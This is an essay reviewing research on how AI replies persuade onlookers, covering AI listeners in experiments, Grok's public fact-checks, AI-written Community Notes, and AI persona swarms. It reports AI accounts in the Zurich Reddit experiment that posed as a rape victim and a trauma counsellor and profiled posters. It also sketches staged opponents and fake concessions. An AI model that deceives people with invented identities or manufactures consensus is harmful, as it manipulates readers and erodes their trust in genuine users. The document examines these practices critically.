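*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* reviews similar work that robotics researchers began before LLMs could hold a conversation. In a 2018 study by Reshmashree Kantharaju and colleagues, several virtual characters could be more persuasive than one, especially when users watched one character persuade another. In 2019, Sho Kaneko and colleagues reported that watching a humanoid robot persuade another agent changed people's liking for a topic more than being addressed directly did. In 2024, Kazuki Sakai and colleagues found that watching two robots come to agree affected people's confidence in an opinion they had already given.

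These results resemble Walster and Festinger's finding that overheard arguments can be more persuasive. People may be persuaded because they resist less when nobody is trying to persuade them, or because they copy the character who gives in. Studies of whether people copy robots have had mixed results. Some used versions of Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people gave plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines because everyone else in the room had. One such study found no significant conformity to robots, another found it, and in a third, children conformed while adults tended to resist.

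Rikuo Sasaki and Michimasa Inaba, who wrote the 2025 review, also ran an experiment on what happens when another listener gives in or refuses. They had 480 people in Japan chat online with an AI that encouraged them to eat regular or balanced meals. For three-quarters of them, a second AI called Yuu joined the conversation as a fellow listener. Yuu raised doubts for the first two turns. In two versions of the experiment it accepted the advice in the third turn, and in another it kept objecting to the end. In some versions, Yuu and the participant had a friendly chat beforehand about exercise, sleep or cleaning.

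Before the conversation, participants said how they ate, and afterwards they said how they would like to eat. The researchers compared the two answers. Nearly anyone might want to eat better than they do, so only the differences between groups are informative. The figures below convert the five-point scale to 100 points.

| What Yuu did | Attitude change compared with having no Yuu |
|---|---|
| Chatted first, then accepted the advice | +7 |
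| Accepted the advice, no chat | −4 |
| Chatted first, then refused the advice | −9 |

Only the 9-point loss was statistically significant compared with having no Yuu. The best version was significantly better than the version in which Yuu refused, by about 16 points. The argument was clearly less persuasive when people saw an AI refuse, but seeing one accept it may have done little more than undo the damage from its earlier objections.

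Participants' ratings of their own messages fit this reading. Participants whose Yuu was going to accept were less receptive in the first one or two turns than those without a Yuu, then became much more receptive in the third, when Yuu switched to accepting. However, they gave these ratings after the conversation, when they already knew how Yuu had responded.

The experiment can't show why the refusals mattered. Yuu gave reasons for its doubts, so participants who saw it hold out also read more arguments against the advice. They may have been weighing those arguments rather than following Yuu. The experiment also had no version in which Yuu refused without the friendly chat, and people may side more readily with an objector they have just got to know.

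The participants also weren't pure onlookers, because the AI was trying to persuade them too. Yuu was in the same position as they were, whereas the man in the hospital thread made the claim under attack. Readers who already share his suspicion of hospital managers may see him as one of their own, but others may see just a stubborn stranger, and his refusal could even make them less sympathetic to his side.

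### When the direct target visibly refuses to budge

Under the hypothesis, a reply's effect on onlookers is separate from its effect on the direct target, so it could persuade onlookers even if it fails to persuade the target. Sasaki and Inaba's result suggests that onlookers may be less persuaded when they see the reply fail.

In the earlier calculation, a 3-point shift among the 200 people who read the reply gave a total of +475. Suppose the man's defiant answer halves that shift to 1.5 points. The total then falls by 300 points to +175, a drop sixty times as large as the 5-point change in his own beliefs. The halving is invented, but even a small effect of his behaviour on other readers could matter more than anything that happens in his own mind.

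When people respond at all, this kind of defiance is far more common than an apology, as Gennaro and colleagues found on Twitter. But silence is more common still, at least after corrections of false news, and Sasaki and Inaba did not test it. Silence may work quite well on onlookers, since the reply is then the last word and they see nobody reject it.

If so, a bot written for onlookers should probably reply once, with its best evidence, and not goad the author into answering. Its operator might also be tempted to run the accounts on both sides and fake a concession, which Yuu shows would take little work.

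An experiment could test this cheaply with mock threads. Every participant would see the hospital post and the same reply, then be randomly assigned to see the man say nothing, repeat his claim, offer a new argument or admit his mistake. If onlookers weigh reasons, only the new argument should make the reply less persuasive. Repeating the claim should also have that effect if onlookers take their cue from the people arguing.

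## AI fact-checks posted in public threads

Any user on X can bring an AI into somebody else's argument by replying to a post, tagging X's chatbot, Grok, and asking something like "is this true?" Grok posts its answer under the question, where anyone reading the thread can see it. The AI search company Perplexity runs a similar account.

If the man had posted his hospital claim on X, a neighbour could have asked Grok about it. Grok would answer the neighbour but judge the man's claim, so the man would still be the direct target. Other readers would be onlookers to an answer addressed to someone else, much like Walster and Festinger's students. The neighbour's question might not be sincere, though, since some users tag Grok just to mock the person who posted. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) used an LLM to sort such requests, and it classed about a quarter as rhetorical or as containing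 no question.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, or 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots. This is by far the largest real case of AI arguing in front of onlookers, since the field experiments with automated replies involved at most about 3,000 people.

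Most of Grok's answers on X have a tiny audience. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 of its replies from spring 2025. X showed the median reply to users 44 times, and it got no likes, reposts or replies. About 80 percent of the requests were replies to a post, which puts Grok's answer two levels below that post. Only 18 percent of the requests asked Grok to verify something, so the typical audience for a fact-check may be different.

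If it isn't very different, the total audience is still large. Half of the replies got at least 44 impressions, so 1.67 million answers would have had at least 37 million impressions in total. But in a single thread, 44 readers who each moved 3 points towards the truth would add only 132 points to the earlier sum, compared with 600 for the 200 readers assumed there.

### Who asks, and about whose posts

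Republicans are much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for a fact-check, and Democrats are more likely to ask Perplexity. Users from both parties ask more often about posts by Republicans. Both bots rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often. Renault and colleagues say this is consistent with earlier work using professional fact-checkers and crowds.

When people ask Grok to check a post, it often rates the post true. Wack and Warren sampled 10 percent of requests such as "is this true" and "fact-check this" from January and February 2026. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of the questioned posts and rated 51.4 percent of those true.

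Because users mostly ask Grok about posts they have reason to doubt, its mistakes are less damaging than those of a bot that checks everything. Suppose the bot in the earlier example, which caught 90 percent of false posts and wrongly disputed 5 percent of true ones, answers only when asked, and half of the posts it sees are false. Out of 1,000 posts, it would correctly dispute 450 and wrongly dispute 25.

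In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30 percent of Grok's answers named a source or included a link, while 60 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches and 10 percent offered no evidence. In experiments on user corrections, adding links did little to make the corrections more effective. The lack of sources may therefore not make Grok less persuasive, but it does make its mistakes harder to spot.

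### How accurate the bots are

Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6 percent of the posts they both rated. On 13.6 percent, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. At least one of them must have been wrong in those cases, so their error rates on the posts they both rated add up to at least 13.6 percent.

Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with human fact-checkers, on only 100 posts. Grok agreed with the humans 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0 percent of the time. The versions of Grok that developers can access directly did better than the one on X, and did not differ significantly from the humans. In a later version of the study, which Wack and Warren summarise, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker on 57.9 percent of ratings for 188 posts, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another on 59.3 percent.

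These figures look poor mainly because fact-checkers often disagree with one another. A bot that agrees with them about as often as they agree with each other could be more or less accurate than they are.

Another comparison uses posts that X's users have publicly marked as misleading. The bots rated 21 to 28 percent of these posts as true, according to *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026). Some of these disagreements are not errors. Wack and Warren looked at posts that users had marked but Grok had called true, and found that 37 percent of the users' objections concerned framing, context, outdated information or side details rather than the main claim.

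Chatbots have more trouble fact-checking breaking news because they have little to draw on. Glauser cites Grok's false claim that a transgender pilot was responsible for a helicopter crash. Chatbots do better on stories that fact-checkers have had time to examine. In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reported surprisingly good results on 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. That test used several chatbots and search engines in private, so it doesn't show how accurate Grok is in a public thread an hour after an event.

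### Whether the answers change beliefs

Nobody has surveyed the people who read Grok's answers on X. The nearest evidence is a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Renault and colleagues showed some of them LLM fact-checks, and told some of that group which model had written the fact-check. The participants were onlookers, as in the experiments on human corrections.

The fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. For comparison, Glauser describes an experiment with more than 14,000 Americans in which fact-checkers' warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28 percent.

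When participants knew that Grok had written the fact-check, Democrats and Republicans responded differently. Naming Perplexity caused no such difference. On X, each answer comes from an account named after the bot, so the results for named bots are more realistic.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) seems to conflict with earlier findings, as it found that an LLM's perceived politics made no difference to how much the LLM reduced trust in false headlines. One possible explanation is that people already have opinions about Grok and its owner, Elon Musk, and respond to those more than to a general sense of a chatbot's politics.

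The AI label doesn't seem to do much harm, though it could have worked like the warnings that Wood and Quinn studied. Bobek and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Chae and Tewksbury in which fact-checks were just as persuasive when readers thought AI was involved. In an experiment with simulated posts described on the LSE USAPP blog (2025), fact-checks labelled as AI seemed especially good at reducing Republicans' engagement with false posts. Tang and colleagues' openly labelled bot also did at least as well as a human user. Perhaps readers treat an AI fact-checker as a reference source and don't suspect an ulterior motive.

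### When the fact-check is wrong

If people trust an AI's verdict when it is right, they will probably also trust it when it is wrong. In the best-known early test, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023), people saw news headlines, some with fact-checks by ChatGPT. The experiment had 2,159 participants, according to PsyPost. ChatGPT correctly identified 90 percent of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones.

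Participants believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labeled them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain. A reader might reasonably think that a claim can't be obviously false if an AI fact-check of it was inconclusive.

Current LLMs make fewer mistakes than that version of ChatGPT, but people still seem to be influenced by the ones they make. The 2026 headline experiment found that wrong and inconclusive fact-checks also changed readers' trust in the news. Mistaken human comments did the same in Stoeckel and colleagues' experiments.

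Grok gave a mixed verdict on 20 percent of the X posts in Wack and Warren's sample. When they asked Perplexity about some of these posts, it could resolve 167 claims and judged 100 of them accurate. If Perplexity was right, Grok's hedging often left readers in doubt about true claims.

Wack and Warren used the same method to check Grok's clear verdicts. Among the claims Perplexity could resolve, it agreed with 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of the "false" ones. If Perplexity was right every time they differed, Grok correctly disputed about four posts for every one it wrongly disputed. That is much worse than the 18 to 1 in the invented example, though Perplexity must have made some of the mistakes itself.

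### Letting the bot do the correcting

Asking Grok is also a way to challenge someone without appearing to. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that users wrote themselves with 50 in which they called on Grok or quoted it. The corrected posts made false claims about elections, vaccines, climate change, immigrants and crime, or mass shootings. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 people who wrote their own corrections had received a personal attack, compared with none of those who used Grok.

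If this difference is real, onlookers could see many more corrections. Many people hesitate to correct others partly because they expect abuse, and this would give them a safe way to object. It would also spare onlookers an exchange of insults.

But the comparison has two serious problems. First, Caramancion counted a bare question to Grok as a correction, and "is this true?" gives people less to be angry about than "you're wrong". Second, he included only corrections that had received at least one reply. Grok's own answer could count as that reply, so a question to Grok could be included even if no human had responded. Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's answers usually get no replies, so asking Grok may look safer partly because its answers get little attention.

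The study also can't show why people asked Grok. They may have wanted to avoid a fight, or just to know the answer. A better test would randomly assign volunteers to correct similar posts either in their own words or by asking Grok, and count only the human replies.

### Community Notes

X has another system for answering posts, called Community Notes. A note is a short correction that X displays directly beneath a post, and it is written entirely for onlookers rather than for the post's author. If the author argues back, the reply goes into the thread below, where it is less visible than it would be after an ordinary reply.

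A note goes through three steps before the public sees it:

1. A volunteer or an AI proposes a note on a post that may be misleading.
2. Other volunteers rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.
3. An algorithm looks for agreement among raters who usually disagree with one another. If there is enough, X displays the note to everyone.

In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to succeed. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, roughly 90 percent of notes are never displayed by X.

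Grok responds faster than Community Notes, though the notes are more prominent. In early 2026 Grok typically answered within a minute. Only 3.3 percent of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample had a displayed note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Volunteers also wrote 2,981 notes saying that a questioned post was not misleading, but X's rules prevent it from displaying such notes.

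In September 2025 X began letting AI accounts propose Community Notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system at X, describes how X admits these accounts. A new AI account first submits 50 trial notes, and software checks that the links work and that the notes aren't abusive and address the post's claims without giving opinions. After that, the account may write more notes per day, up to 500, if raters like them.

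The AI accounts find posts through users' requests for notes and through replies such as "@grok is this true?", so asking Grok a question can help bring about a note. Bobek and colleagues found no link between the number of questions to Grok and later notes, but their data come from spring 2025, before AI accounts could write notes.

Soon after the launch, eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10 percent of the notes X displayed each day, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Indicator found that eight AI accounts were writing 50.3 percent by May 2026. In June, X's own AI, the Community Writer, alone wrote 52 percent.

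X labels AI notes in purple text on the rating form and on each note's detail page. Someone who reads only the note under the post may not realise that an AI wrote it.

The Community Writer predicts whether raters will find a draft helpful, and discards it if they probably won't. Once a note is up for rating, the system checks the ratings every minute and deletes the note if it is likely to fail. This saves volunteers' time, but it also selects for approval, and for accuracy only as far as raters can recognise it. They seem to recognise it well on at least one subject, as Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97 percent of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, though people rather than AI wrote those notes.

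### Human and AI notes on the same posts

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran the first field test of AI notes, from November 2025 to January 2026. One LLM searched the web and X, and another, GPT-5-mini, used the results to decide whether a post needed a note and, if so, to write it. GPT-5-mini wrote no note for about a third of the posts it considered. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare the 1,614 AI notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same set of posts.

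| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| X displayed the note | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Final status "not helpful" | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Favourable raters who praised the sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Critical raters who called it argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Critical raters who called it incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Critical raters who said the post needed no note | 36.6% | 25.7% |

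*The last four rows cover posts with both kinds of note. Raters who chose "somewhat helpful" could give both praise and criticism.*

X displayed fewer of the AI's notes, but the comparison favored people, who could write a note immediately. At the time, an AI had to wait until enough users had flagged the post. On posts with both kinds of note, people wrote two-thirds of theirs before the AI wrote its own, and earlier notes collect more ratings.

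Individual ratings avoid some of this problem. In a model that allows for differences between raters and between notes, politically neutral raters scored the AI's notes 9.8 points higher out of 100 than human ones. The advantage was 9.5 points among raters on the left and only 1.2 on the right, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Li and Bakker say that the AI's advantage held across the political spectrum, which is true of the simple averages but not clearly of the model's estimates.

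In the closest comparison, people rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. They gave both the same rating 71 percent of the time. When they preferred one, they chose the AI's note 54 percent of the time. So the AI's notes were about as good as the volunteers' notes, and perhaps slightly better.

Its main fault was correcting things that needed no correction, such as jokes, satire and personal opinions, which it sometimes took literally. The R Street Institute (2026), a US think tank, studied seven months of AI notes and found that raters made the same complaint. Unnecessary notes could irritate readers the way a pedantic human corrector does, though the rating system should keep most of them off the site.

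The R Street study also found that AI writers needed 304 ratings for each note that X displayed, compared with 908 for human writers. In February 2026, X introduced notes that Grok drafts and then revises in response to volunteers' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that the suggestions improved the notes. X still displayed a smaller share of these notes than of those written by people or AI alone, mainly because too few volunteers took part.

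Raters approved of notes from AI even though they could see which ones those were. But they were volunteers judging whether a note was helpful. Like the raters in Cima and colleagues' study of counter-speech, they did not say whether what they read had changed their minds.

### What notes do to posts and their authors

There is good evidence that notes change what onlookers do. Miller and colleagues cite one study that found reposts fell 46 percent after X attached a note, and another that found misleading posts spread 62 percent less.

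The second study also found that a note raised the odds of the author deleting the post by 103 percent. If 5 percent of authors would delete such a post without a note, just under 10 percent would delete it with one.

*Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that notes have typically appeared after about 80 percent of a post's engagement has happened. If a post would have got 1,000 reposts without a note, about 800 of them would come before the note appeared. A note that prevents 46 percent of the remaining 200 would prevent only 92 reposts.

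The same delay would affect the hospital post. If 1,600 of its 2,000 viewers saw the post before the note appeared, half of the remaining 400 would have to read the note to match the 200 readers assumed for an ordinary reply. That seems possible, because a note is right under the post and viewers can see it without opening the replies.

People whose posts receive a note don't seem to learn much from it. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared on one of their posts. They compared these posts with similar ones whose proposed notes X had not displayed.

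After a first note, people's posting changed by an estimated −0.1 percent (95 percent confidence interval −2.7 to 2.6), and the number of misleading posts they wrote did not change significantly overall. The quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading material posted 10.2 percent more afterwards. They may also have written 8.3 percent more misleading posts, though the evidence is only suggestive.

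Together, these studies of notes come closer than any other evidence from a live platform to supporting both halves of the hypothesis. They found that onlookers share less and that people whose posts get notes carry on as before. But the studies measured behaviour rather than belief, and people wrote most of the notes. Raters like AI notes about as much as human ones, so AI notes may well have similar effects, but no published study seems to have tested them separately.

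There is even less evidence about Grok's replies. No study seems to have measured whether they reduce reposts, prompt deletions or change what people write next in the thread. X now limits Grok's answers to paying subscribers when demand is high, so whether a non-subscriber gets an answer depends on how busy Grok is. Researchers might be able to estimate roughly what effect the answers have by comparing similar posts from just before and just after a limit begins.

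### Whether AI is replacing human note-writers

People wrote fewer Community Notes after Grok arrived on X in March 2025. In a working paper described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the previous three months to project what would have happened without Grok. Over the next three months, note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection.

The timing alone doesn't show that Grok caused the fall. Grok became available to everyone at once, so there was no group of users without it for comparison. The three months before the launch also included a change of US president, which may have given volunteers more to correct than usual. Renault and colleagues noticed the same fall and suspect that people use Grok instead of notes, but they say their data don't establish a causal effect.

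People may be producing fewer of the notes displayed on X than they did before AI note-writers arrived. Miller and colleagues call the AI writers an addition to human work, and point out that X displayed 86 percent more notes per day in September 2026 than just before the first AI writer began. But one AI account, the Community Writer, was producing 52 percent of displayed notes in June. If that share held until September, all other writers, human and AI, were producing about 89 displayed notes for every 100 that people had produced before. Some of those 89 came from other AI accounts, so people would have produced fewer than 89.

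Volunteers may have been losing interest anyway, as Indicator had reported in October 2025. They may also be leaving posts to the AI once it has written a note. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42 percent have notes only from AI. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that volunteers saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. The AI could be covering posts that people would have missed, or it could be writing notes before they do.

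If volunteers who stop writing notes also stop rating them, the loss would affect AI notes too, because X can't display any note until enough people have rated it.

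## Risks to online discussion

X decides which AI accounts may write Community Notes, limits how many notes each can write, and shows raters which notes came from AI. Ordinary replies usually have no such checks. Whoever answers the hospital post could be running ten accounts, and the two thousand people scrolling past would have no way to tell.

### Manufactured consensus

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that her local hospital turns away patients over eighty. Ten commenters who appear to be her neighbours then say that it does. If they are real neighbours who judge independently, and each is 1.5 times as likely to say so when the claim is true as when it is false, she should multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, which raises her estimate to about 98 percent. But if one operator wrote all ten comments, and would have written them whether or not the claim was true, they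 are not evidence and her estimate should stay at 50 percent.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that AI will make this kind of manufactured consensus cheaper and harder to spot. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. One operator runs thousands of AI personas. Each has its own memory and history, and they pursue the same goal in different words.
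2. The personas join separate communities, pick up the local slang and like one another's posts.
3. Readers see apparently unconnected people agreeing, and adjust their opinions to fit in with their peers more than to fit the evidence.
4. Some readers repeat the claim, so real people add to the false majority.
5. When people find out how much of the conversation was artificial, they stop trusting genuine users too, and some retreat into private groups.

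The evidence is best for the first step. LLMs can write persuasive text in bulk, and people in some studies rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than human-written ones. Deepfakes and fabricated news outlets appeared in 2024 election campaigns. But Schroeder and colleagues describe real operations that are simpler than the swarms they fear, and they call the later harms "conditional claims that may materialize".

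When Russia's Internet Research Agency, a state-backed group, tried to influence Americans on Twitter in 2016, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues, who cite this example, point to the cost and slowness of human staff, which AI could overcome. But the figures also suggest that the agency had trouble reaching people, and cheaper writing doesn't solve that by itself.

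Experiments give the third step partial support. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, gave randomly chosen comments on a news-sharing site a single fake upvote. Those comments received ratings about 25 percent higher than comments left alone. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect because other users cancelled them out. Ratings don't directly measure belief, though, and in experiments by Stoeckel and colleagues, extra likes and critical comments didn't make people doubt a post any more than one critical comment did.

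Visible agreement may affect norms more than it affects factual beliefs. In Zapata and colleagues' cartoons, a group's behaviour changed how harmful racist abuse seemed. There is therefore better evidence for worrying that a swarm of AI accounts could make contempt for an ethnic group look normal than that it could spread a rumour about a hospital.

### Staged opponents

An operator can also write both sides of an argument, using one account to make the operator's case and a second to dispute it badly and then concede. Readers may think they have heard both sides, as Mill wanted, even though the operator chose what the other side would say.

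No public report seems to document a campaign that staged a weak opponent to win over readers. The Internet Research Agency did run accounts on opposing sides, and in May 2016 two of its Facebook pages promoted rival demonstrations outside an Islamic centre in Houston. That looks more like an attempt to inflame both sides than to help one win.

According to Tadepalli (2026) in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, many of the influence operations that OpenAI has exposed used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. However, those operators were faking an interested audience rather than an opponent.

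The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody stages arguments between accounts they control. Detection systems usually look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike, so they can miss accounts that argue with each other. A better clue would be two accounts that keep meeting in different threads, with the same one losing the argument every time.

### The secret experiment on r/changemyview

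Researchers at the University of Zurich ran the best-documented covert AI debate agents. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used them to answer posts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, from accounts that posed as ordinary people. Users of the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's draft summary, describes the procedure:

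1. Software removed posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. Chance decided which of three kinds of reply each remaining post would get.
3. For one kind, an LLM read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
4. LLMs drafted 16 replies, and an LLM judge picked the winner in a knockout tournament.
5. An account posted the winning reply after a random delay, usually of around a quarter of an hour. The team says a researcher reviewed every comment.

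The main measure was how many replies earned a delta.

| Reply | What the LLM had to work with | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | The post and guesses about the poster | 18.0% | 13 to 25% |
| Generic | The post | 16.8% | 12 to 23% |
| In the forum's style | The post, plus training on past winning replies | 9.0% | 5 to 14% |
| Human replies | – | 2.7% | 2 to 3% |

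Guessing personal details added almost nothing. The gap between AI and humans is large, but the comparison wasn't randomised, and it compared the best of 16 AI drafts with every direct reply by every user, including hurried ones. Even so, the personalised and generic AI replies each did better than about 98 or 99 percent of individual users who had commented at least 30 times in a year. A bigger worry is that the team replied to 1,061 posts but counted only 478, because the rest later disappeared from the forum. If the people who wrote the missing posts conceded more or less often than the others, the percentages are inaccurate.

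Some of the accounts' success may have come from lying. The moderators' announcement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and someone who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. Reddit later let the moderators release an archive of 1,532 comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) found that 43 percent of the comments claimed some personal identity and 65 percent appealed to first-hand experience. Nobody can tell from the archive which lies worked, because it doesn't show which model or condition produced each comment.

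The experiment provides a lot of evidence about direct targets, and most of it counts against the idea that they never concede in public. But these people had asked for counterarguments, unlike the man in the hospital thread, and they were posting on a forum where conceding is a courtesy and causes little embarrassment.

The Zurich draft reports very little about silent readers. The only sign of their reaction is the "karma", or net votes, that the accounts collected, which came to more than 10,000 points, or around 7 per comment in the archive. A reader may have voted for a comment because it changed her mind or because she already agreed with it. The draft doesn't separately count the deltas that readers awarded to comments that changed their view, but a future study could, since the forum's rules let any reader award one, not just the original poster.

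#### The complaint and the unpublished paper

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and told the forum on 26 April. They objected that the researchers had experimented on people without consent, invented identities and profiled posters. They also said the team had switched from its planned "values based arguments" to personalised ones without going back to the ethics commission.

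The commission had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, but its advice wasn't binding. The commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning and said it had no power to block publication. The university at first defended publishing, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important.

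That position lasted only a few days. Reddit banned the accounts, and its top lawyer said the company was considering legal action, as 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reported. The university then said the results would not be published. The researchers apologised and, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, permanently stopped using the data.

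The researchers had argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum, with no unwitting participants. The researchers have a point, because people in OpenAI's tests rated the quality of arguments, and a highly rated argument doesn't necessarily change minds. But they could have asked the moderators to announce that some commenters over the next few months would be AI, without saying which, so that anyone who disliked the idea could stay away. The moderators say they would have refused this team, but the researchers could then have looked for a forum that would agree.

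#### Why secrecy did damage

People on r/changemyview often argue from experience, and readers usually have to take their word for it. Once readers learn that software wrote an account of a rape, they have a reason to doubt the next person who describes one, even if that person is telling the truth. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asking whether the forum can still serve its purpose if people don't trust that they are talking to humans.

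That doubt will fall more heavily on people who correct others, because they are saying something that somebody disagrees with. *The Role of AI in Counterspeech* (Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people who knew Twitter well were more likely to take an account for a bot if they disagreed with what it said. So covert bots give the man in the hospital thread, and any reader who agrees with him, an easy excuse to dismiss a neighbour who tells him he is wrong.

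The experiment gives readers reason to be more suspicious, but they can't tell which accounts deserve it, so they end up trusting honest people less as well. Some extra suspicion is probably healthy, and one could argue that the experiment did readers a favour because they were too trusting to begin with.

### Using one person to reach others

Someone who still hopes to persuade the man in the hospital thread has practical reasons to treat him well. She needs to find out why he believes the claim, and mocking him would end the conversation. Once she is writing only for the onlookers, she no longer has those reasons. She may do better by answering the silliest version of what he said, or by goading him into an outburst. Immanuel Kant's objection to using people merely as a means then applies, because she is using the man only to influence the onlookers.

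The obvious reply is that public argument has always had an audience. Barristers question witnesses for the jury's benefit, and nobody expects candidates in a televised debate to persuade each other. The man also posted his claim to influence the two thousand people who would see it, so he has little reason to complain when someone answers him in front of them.

I think the comparison with a candidates' debate justifies an AI answering someone publicly, but not treating him unfairly. Candidates have agreed to take part and get equal time. Someone arguing with an AI faces an account that can keep replying indefinitely and may have read his last hundred posts, as the software in the University of Zurich's Reddit experiment did. A reasonable test is whether the AI's reply would still be decent if he were its only reader. It would have to address what he said and give him evidence he could check.

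Passing this test shouldn't make the operator much less persuasive, since onlookers may respond best to a sincere attempt to talk to the person being argued with. But that tempts operators to fake sincerity, which an LLM can do as easily as it can pose as a trauma counsellor.

Arguing for onlookers may also harm other people. Obermaier and colleagues warn that counter-speech can provoke someone who posted an insult into attacking the insulted person more aggressively. That risk falls on that person rather than the bot, and an operator who measures only readers' opinions will miss it.

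Cima and colleagues recommend human review, limits on profiling, and ways for users and communities to contest automated replies or opt out of them. An opt-out for individuals would let the people who spread the most false claims avoid correction. An opt-out for communities seems better, because their human members could still object to false claims.

### Crowding people out

Some of Wang and colleagues' participants were glad to leave the arguing to Civilbot, and volunteers wrote fewer Community Notes after Grok arrived. Obermaier and colleagues fear that very large numbers of AI replies could drown out genuine conversation, which they call "censorship by noise". However, they say there is very little evidence about what happens at that scale.

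*The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest experiment, which is small. In it, 680 Americans in groups of five discussed cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, and the others had one of four tools: a chatbot, suggested replies, feedback on drafts, or suggestions for starting a conversation.

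People with AI tools wrote longer comments, and with the chatbot the average rose from 19 words to 29. But comments attracted more dislikes in all four AI conditions, and people with the chatbot or the conversation starters found other participants' comments less informative and lower in quality. Møller and colleagues also report that the quality of later human conversation fell once AI had entered a thread.

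Suspicion of AI use also rose. Participants in the groups without AI thought that about 14 percent of the others were using it, when none were. In the AI groups, participants' estimates were between 38 and 44 percent. Those groups were made up of people writing with AI help rather than bots, and having a tool yourself is a good reason to suspect that others have it. Each condition had only about 27 groups, and people in the same group read the same comments, so the results are less precise than the total of 680 participants would suggest.

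The best reply to the worry that AI will crowd out human responses is that many posts would get none anyway. In one study that Obermaier and colleagues cite, only 25 percent of Germans who had seen hate speech online had ever intervened. Obermaier and colleagues suggest that AI supply facts and point out contradictions while people express empathy and solidarity. Civilbot's readers wanted a similar division of work.

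Posting many replies is harder to justify than posting one, because extra corrections seem to add little and each may help the thread spread. Engagement with hateful posts on Twitter fell after one reply, but nobody has tested the effect of twenty replies.

### Why AI persuasion is hard to find outside experiments

Several writers have pointed out in recent months that AI persuasion has had few visible effects outside experiments, though we should see them by now if AI is as persuasive as the experiments suggest.

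Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with an LLM, compared with $100 by traditional methods. LLMs produce text for almost nothing, but campaigns still have to pay to reach people, so the saving is only about a quarter to a half.

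Tadepalli looked for effects of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans, who did about 90 percent of that spending, lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, 1.7 percent of whom responded. Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake social media accounts that argued for letting the chip company Nvidia sell to China, but doubts that they changed anybody's mind.

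In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) gives more weight to the absence of real-world effects than to the experiments. Linch guesses that AI is currently between an ordinary person and a typical professional at persuasion, broadly defined.

The absence could mean that the effects are weak, or that nobody is measuring them well. The evidence points to some of each.

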